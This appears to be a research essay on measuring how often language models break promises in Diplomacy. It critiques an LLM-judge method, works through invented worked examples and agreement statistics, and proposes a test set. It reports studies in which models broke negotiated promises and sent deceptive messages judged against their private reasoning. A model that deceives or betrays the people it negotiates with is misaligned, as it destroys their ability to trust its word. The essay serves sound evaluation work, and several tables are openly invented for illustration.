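Duffy and colleagues (AAAI 2026) studied four language models from 2025, each of which played France in eight games. They used two instances of GPT-4o as judges. The first looked for promises in France's messages and classified each as defence, neutrality, joint attack or support. The second decided whether France had kept them. The betrayal rate is the share of promises that the second judge classified as broken.

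Mean rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, but the differences between types of promise were larger.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Joint attack | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

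Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep, such as neutrality, and break those that would limit their freedom most. That may be right, but promises of support and joint attacks are also the ones their method is most likely to misjudge.

Part of the difficulty is that the "conditional" label covers only some conditional promises. Under the prompt, which Duffy and colleagues print in full, the first judge should label a promise "conditional" if it is "contingent on the recipient taking action". This covers "if you leave Burgundy, I will support you into Belgium", but not "if Russia leaves Galicia" or "if I take Munich". The other two labels, "specific" and "general", don't concern conditions.

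A more accurate label would not help much by itself. The second judge can only mark a promise as kept or not kept, so it cannot record that a promise lapsed. Its prompt also requires it to decide from the sender's later actions, but a condition about Galicia depends on Russia's orders. If France promised support on condition of Russia leaving Galicia, and Russia stayed, the judge might consider only the missing support, because the prompt lists failure to provide promised support as a factor.

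Timing probably also matters. The second judge compares each promise with the next set of orders in the same phase. Suppose France writes in spring, "If I take Munich, I will support you into Tyrolia in the fall." France's spring orders cannot include that support, so a judge that follows the method literally will find the promise unfulfilled before it is due. Unconditional promises for a later phase have the same problem.

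These errors affect promises of neutrality much less. A power can stay neutral without giving a particular order. If the engine rejects a unit's order, the unit holds, which is usually consistent with neutrality but could make a promise of support look broken. These differences would raise the betrayal rates for support and joint attacks even if the models were equally sincere about every type of promise.

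The prompt's question about pressure makes the rates harder to interpret. The second judge must consider whether the promiser was "under severe pressure", and one of its labels for a betrayal is "under_pressure". That label suggests that a promise broken under pressure still counts as broken. But a judge could treat the question as a reason to excuse the promiser and answer that the promise was kept, which would make the rate too low.

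The results may also include fewer conditional promises because, when there were several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one the first judge was most confident about. A plain "I will support you" probably gets a higher confidence score than a promise with many conditions.

Nobody has measured the size of these effects, but we can calculate how large they would have to be to explain the results. For every 100 promises of support that Qwen3 made, the judge called about 74 broken. For that rate to fall to Qwen3's 25.3% for neutrality, the judge would have to have wrongly called about 66 lapsed promises broken. That seems too many for outside conditions alone to explain, so the gap between support and neutrality is probably partly real. The exact percentages are much less certain.

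A model's overall rate also depends on its mix of promises. Joint attacks made up 47.9% of Kimi-K2's promises, and the judge called 61.6% of those broken, which accounts for 29.5 of the 51.2 percentage points in its overall rate. If a fifth of those apparent breaches had been lapsed promises, the overall rate would have been about 48%.

### Other measures from 2026

*Cooperate to Compete* reports that humans followed 65.4% of their agreements in its conquest game, compared with 70.2% for a mixed group of language models and 77.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between humans and the mixed group could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

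The study measures deception separately by comparing a model's messages with its private reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group, even though it followed more of its agreements. A low betrayal rate therefore doesn't show that a player was honest in negotiation.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six simple games, each played once. Each model made a public announcement about its own action, so the researchers could compare the announcement directly with what the model did. Models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. This is a share of all the combinations of announcements the researchers tested, so it does not measure how often models would break promises they had negotiated themselves.

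Shi and colleagues also classify each departure by its effect on the player and on the group. A "selfish" departure helps the player but harms the group, while a "win-win" departure helps both. Diplomacy researchers could classify breaches in a similar way, although this would not settle whether a promise was due.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) compares an agent's private plan, public announcement and final action in repeated games. The agent shows "promise deception" when its announcement differs from its plan, and "commitment breaking" when its action differs from its announcement. The study's premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement differed from the plan.

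A Diplomacy study could use the promise deception rate for insincere promises that lapse, which it has to report separately from betrayals.

### One hundred invented promises

The following numbers are invented to show how much the choice of rate can matter. A language model makes 100 promises in a set of games and does not carry out 40 of them. For 18 of the 100, an outside condition that the promise depended on fails. The model does not carry out 15 of those 18 promises, but carries out the other three anyway.

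| | Performed | Not performed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise was due | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| Outside condition failed | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Counting every unperformed promise as a betrayal gives a raw rate of 40%. Counting only due promises gives 25 breaches out of 82, or 30.5%. Counting lapsed promises as trivially fulfilled gives 25 breaches out of all 100 promises, or 25%.

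The raw rate is an average of two other rates, weighted by the number of promises of each kind:

(82/100 × 25/82) + (18/100 × 15/18) = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40

The model did not perform 30.5% of its due promises and 83.3% of its lapsed ones, so including the lapsed promises raises the betrayal rate. This will usually happen, since a player has little reason to give support it does not owe.

Suppose re-adjudication and the messages show that the promiser unfairly caused four of the 15 failures, for example by secretly asking an outsider to block the promiser's own attack. Those four promises count as due and broken under the earlier verdict table, so the numerator and denominator each increase by four. The rate becomes 29/86, or 33.7%.

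The choice of rate can also change which of two models looks more reliable. Suppose Model A makes 100 promises with no conditions and breaks 30. Model B makes 100 promises, of which 20 lapse and go unperformed, and breaks 24 of the other 80. Both models break 30% of the promises that did not lapse. The raw rate counts lapsed promises as broken, which raises Model B's rate to 44% and makes it look much less reliable than Model A. If lapsed promises count as kept, Model B's rate falls to 24% and it looks more reliable than Model A.

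### Counts and bounds

A study should publish the counts behind its rate so that readers who would judge an excuse differently can calculate their own rate. In the invented example in the table below, the annotators cannot tell whether the condition came true for five of the unperformed promises and three of the performed ones.

| Count | What belongs in it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The promise was due and the promiser performed it | 54 |
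| Broken | The promise was due, and the promiser neither performed it nor had an accepted excuse | 20 |
| Lapsed | The condition failed without unfair interference by the promiser | 14 |
| Prevented | The promiser unfairly made the condition fail | 4 |
| Undetermined | The evidence does not settle the verdict | 8 |

The betrayal rate is between 26.0% and 31.6%, depending on which of the eight undetermined promises were due. It is lowest, at 20 breaches among 77 due promises, if the three performed promises were due and the five unperformed ones lapsed. It is highest, at 25 breaches among 79 due promises, if the five were due and the three lapsed.

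Adding the four prevented promises to both the numerator and the denominator raises the bounds to 29.6% and 34.9%. Publishing both ranges is best because prevention is a judgement about fairness that often depends on private messages, and another researcher may reasonably reject some of the four cases. The annotator should also mark which prevented promises the promiser could no longer have performed.

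A few promises need separate treatment:

- If the promiser had an accepted excuse, such as an honest wrong forecast, the promise stays among those that were due but does not count as broken or kept. The study should list it separately.
- If the annotators know that a promise was due and unperformed but can't settle the excuse, it belongs under "undetermined". It stays in the denominator for both bounds and counts as a breach only for the upper one.
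- If the promisee released the promiser before the promise was due, or the promiser withdrew in time, the promise leaves the calculation.
- If a vague condition has several plausible readings that lead to different verdicts, the promise is undetermined.

Some promises are impossible to keep from the start. For example, France might promise to support Italy into Tyrolia from Burgundy, which does not border Tyrolia. Tang and colleagues separate promises that an assistant could never carry out from feasible ones that it later breaks, because the first kind is already defective when the assistant makes it. A Diplomacy study should likewise count impossible promises separately from ordinary betrayals, since France may have misread the map or may have been trying to fool Italy.

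Researchers should count promises instead of messages and explain how they treat repetitions. If Austria mentions the move to Albania in three messages, it has still made only one promise. Researchers should also publish betrayal rates for each type of promise, separating promises with an outside condition from those without one. If the gap in betrayal rates between support promises and neutrality promises remains among unconditional promises, outside conditions cannot explain it.

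The lower and upper bounds account only for missing evidence. The study also needs a confidence interval to show how much the rate might change if the same models played again. Promises in the same game are not independent, because one betrayal can lead to several others. A simple way to account for this is to repeatedly draw a new set of whole games at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and calculate the rate for each set. With eight games per model, as in the study by Duffy and colleagues, the interval may be wide. Three of their four models varied considerably from game to game.

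### Two annotators

At least two people should judge the same sample of promises without seeing each other's answers. Each fills in the annotation record from the messages before looking at the orders, then checks whether the condition was met and reaches a verdict. A third person can settle disagreements, but the study should report how often the first two agreed beforehand.

Duffy and colleagues tested their method on 50 messages with three judges, who agreed 84% of the time. All three judges were GPT-4o with different randomness settings. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o was fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was right, because no human took part and three copies of a model could all make the same mistake about a condition.

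The researchers also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.84, a kappa of 0.5 implies chance agreement of 0.68. Two judges would agree that often by chance if both gave one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When one answer is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the judges rarely disagree.

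This problem is likely with outside conditions, since most promises won't have one. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) also had uneven labels and used Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to them. For two answers given 80% and 20% of the time, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the same 84% agreement scores about 0.76. A study of promises should report the raw agreement and both measures.

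In the study by Li and colleagues, three experts labelled 128 Diplomacy messages for tactics such as apologies and reasoning, with an average agreement (AC1) of 0.678. Crowd workers agreed with the experts much less than language models did. The models did best when their prompts included both the written instructions and examples from the experts. Spotting an apology is easier than deciding whether Russia's move excuses Austria from a promise, so researchers can't assume that the same models would judge promises well. They can still have experts label a sample first and then test the model against those labels.

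Annotators can agree on the final verdict while disagreeing about the condition. If Austria moves to Albania as promised, two annotators may both write "kept" even though one never noticed that the promise depended on Russia. The study should therefore report agreement separately on whether a message contains a promise, whether that promise has an outside condition, whether the condition came true, and what the verdict is.

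### A test set of outside conditions

A random sample of messages may contain very few promises with outside conditions. A judge could get all of them wrong and still score well overall, so researchers need a separate test set of these promises. They can take some from real games and write others, with a matching game record for each. Each example below would test for a different mistake.

| Promise | What happens | Correct verdict |
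|---|---|---|
| Austria: "If no Russian unit is in Galicia after spring, I will move Trieste to Albania in the fall." | The Russian army tries to leave and bounces; Austria stays in Trieste | Lapsed |
| The same promise | The Russian army leaves and no other Russian unit enters; Austria stays in Trieste without an excuse | Broken |
| Italy: "I will stay out of Tyrolia this spring unless France enters Piedmont this spring." | Italy has good reason to expect a French attack; France enters Piedmont and Italy enters Tyrolia | Lapsed |
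| Italy: "If my unit in Serbia gets dislodged, I will retreat to Budapest." | The unit stays in Serbia, so Italy orders no retreat | Lapsed |
| France: "If I take Munich this spring, I will support you into Tyrolia in the fall." | France secretly asks England to cut the support for its attack, which then fails | Prevented |
| Italy: "If I'm way ahead on centers, you get more of France." | Italy has two more centres than England and gives up nothing | Undetermined |

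Pairs like the first two are especially useful because the promise is the same and only the game record differs. A judge that gives both the same verdict has probably ignored the condition. The set should also include some lapsed promises that the promiser performed anyway. Otherwise, a judge could learn to call a promise lapsed whenever the message contains an "if" and the promised order is missing.

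The most important result is the share of lapsed promises that the judge calls broken, since each one adds a false betrayal. A test with about 100 lapsed promises would estimate that share to within roughly ten percentage points. In the first version of the invented example, which has 18 lapsed promises, a judge that called 30% of them broken would add about five false breaches to the 25 real ones. The betrayal rate would rise from 30.5% to about 35%, even if the judge got every due promise right.
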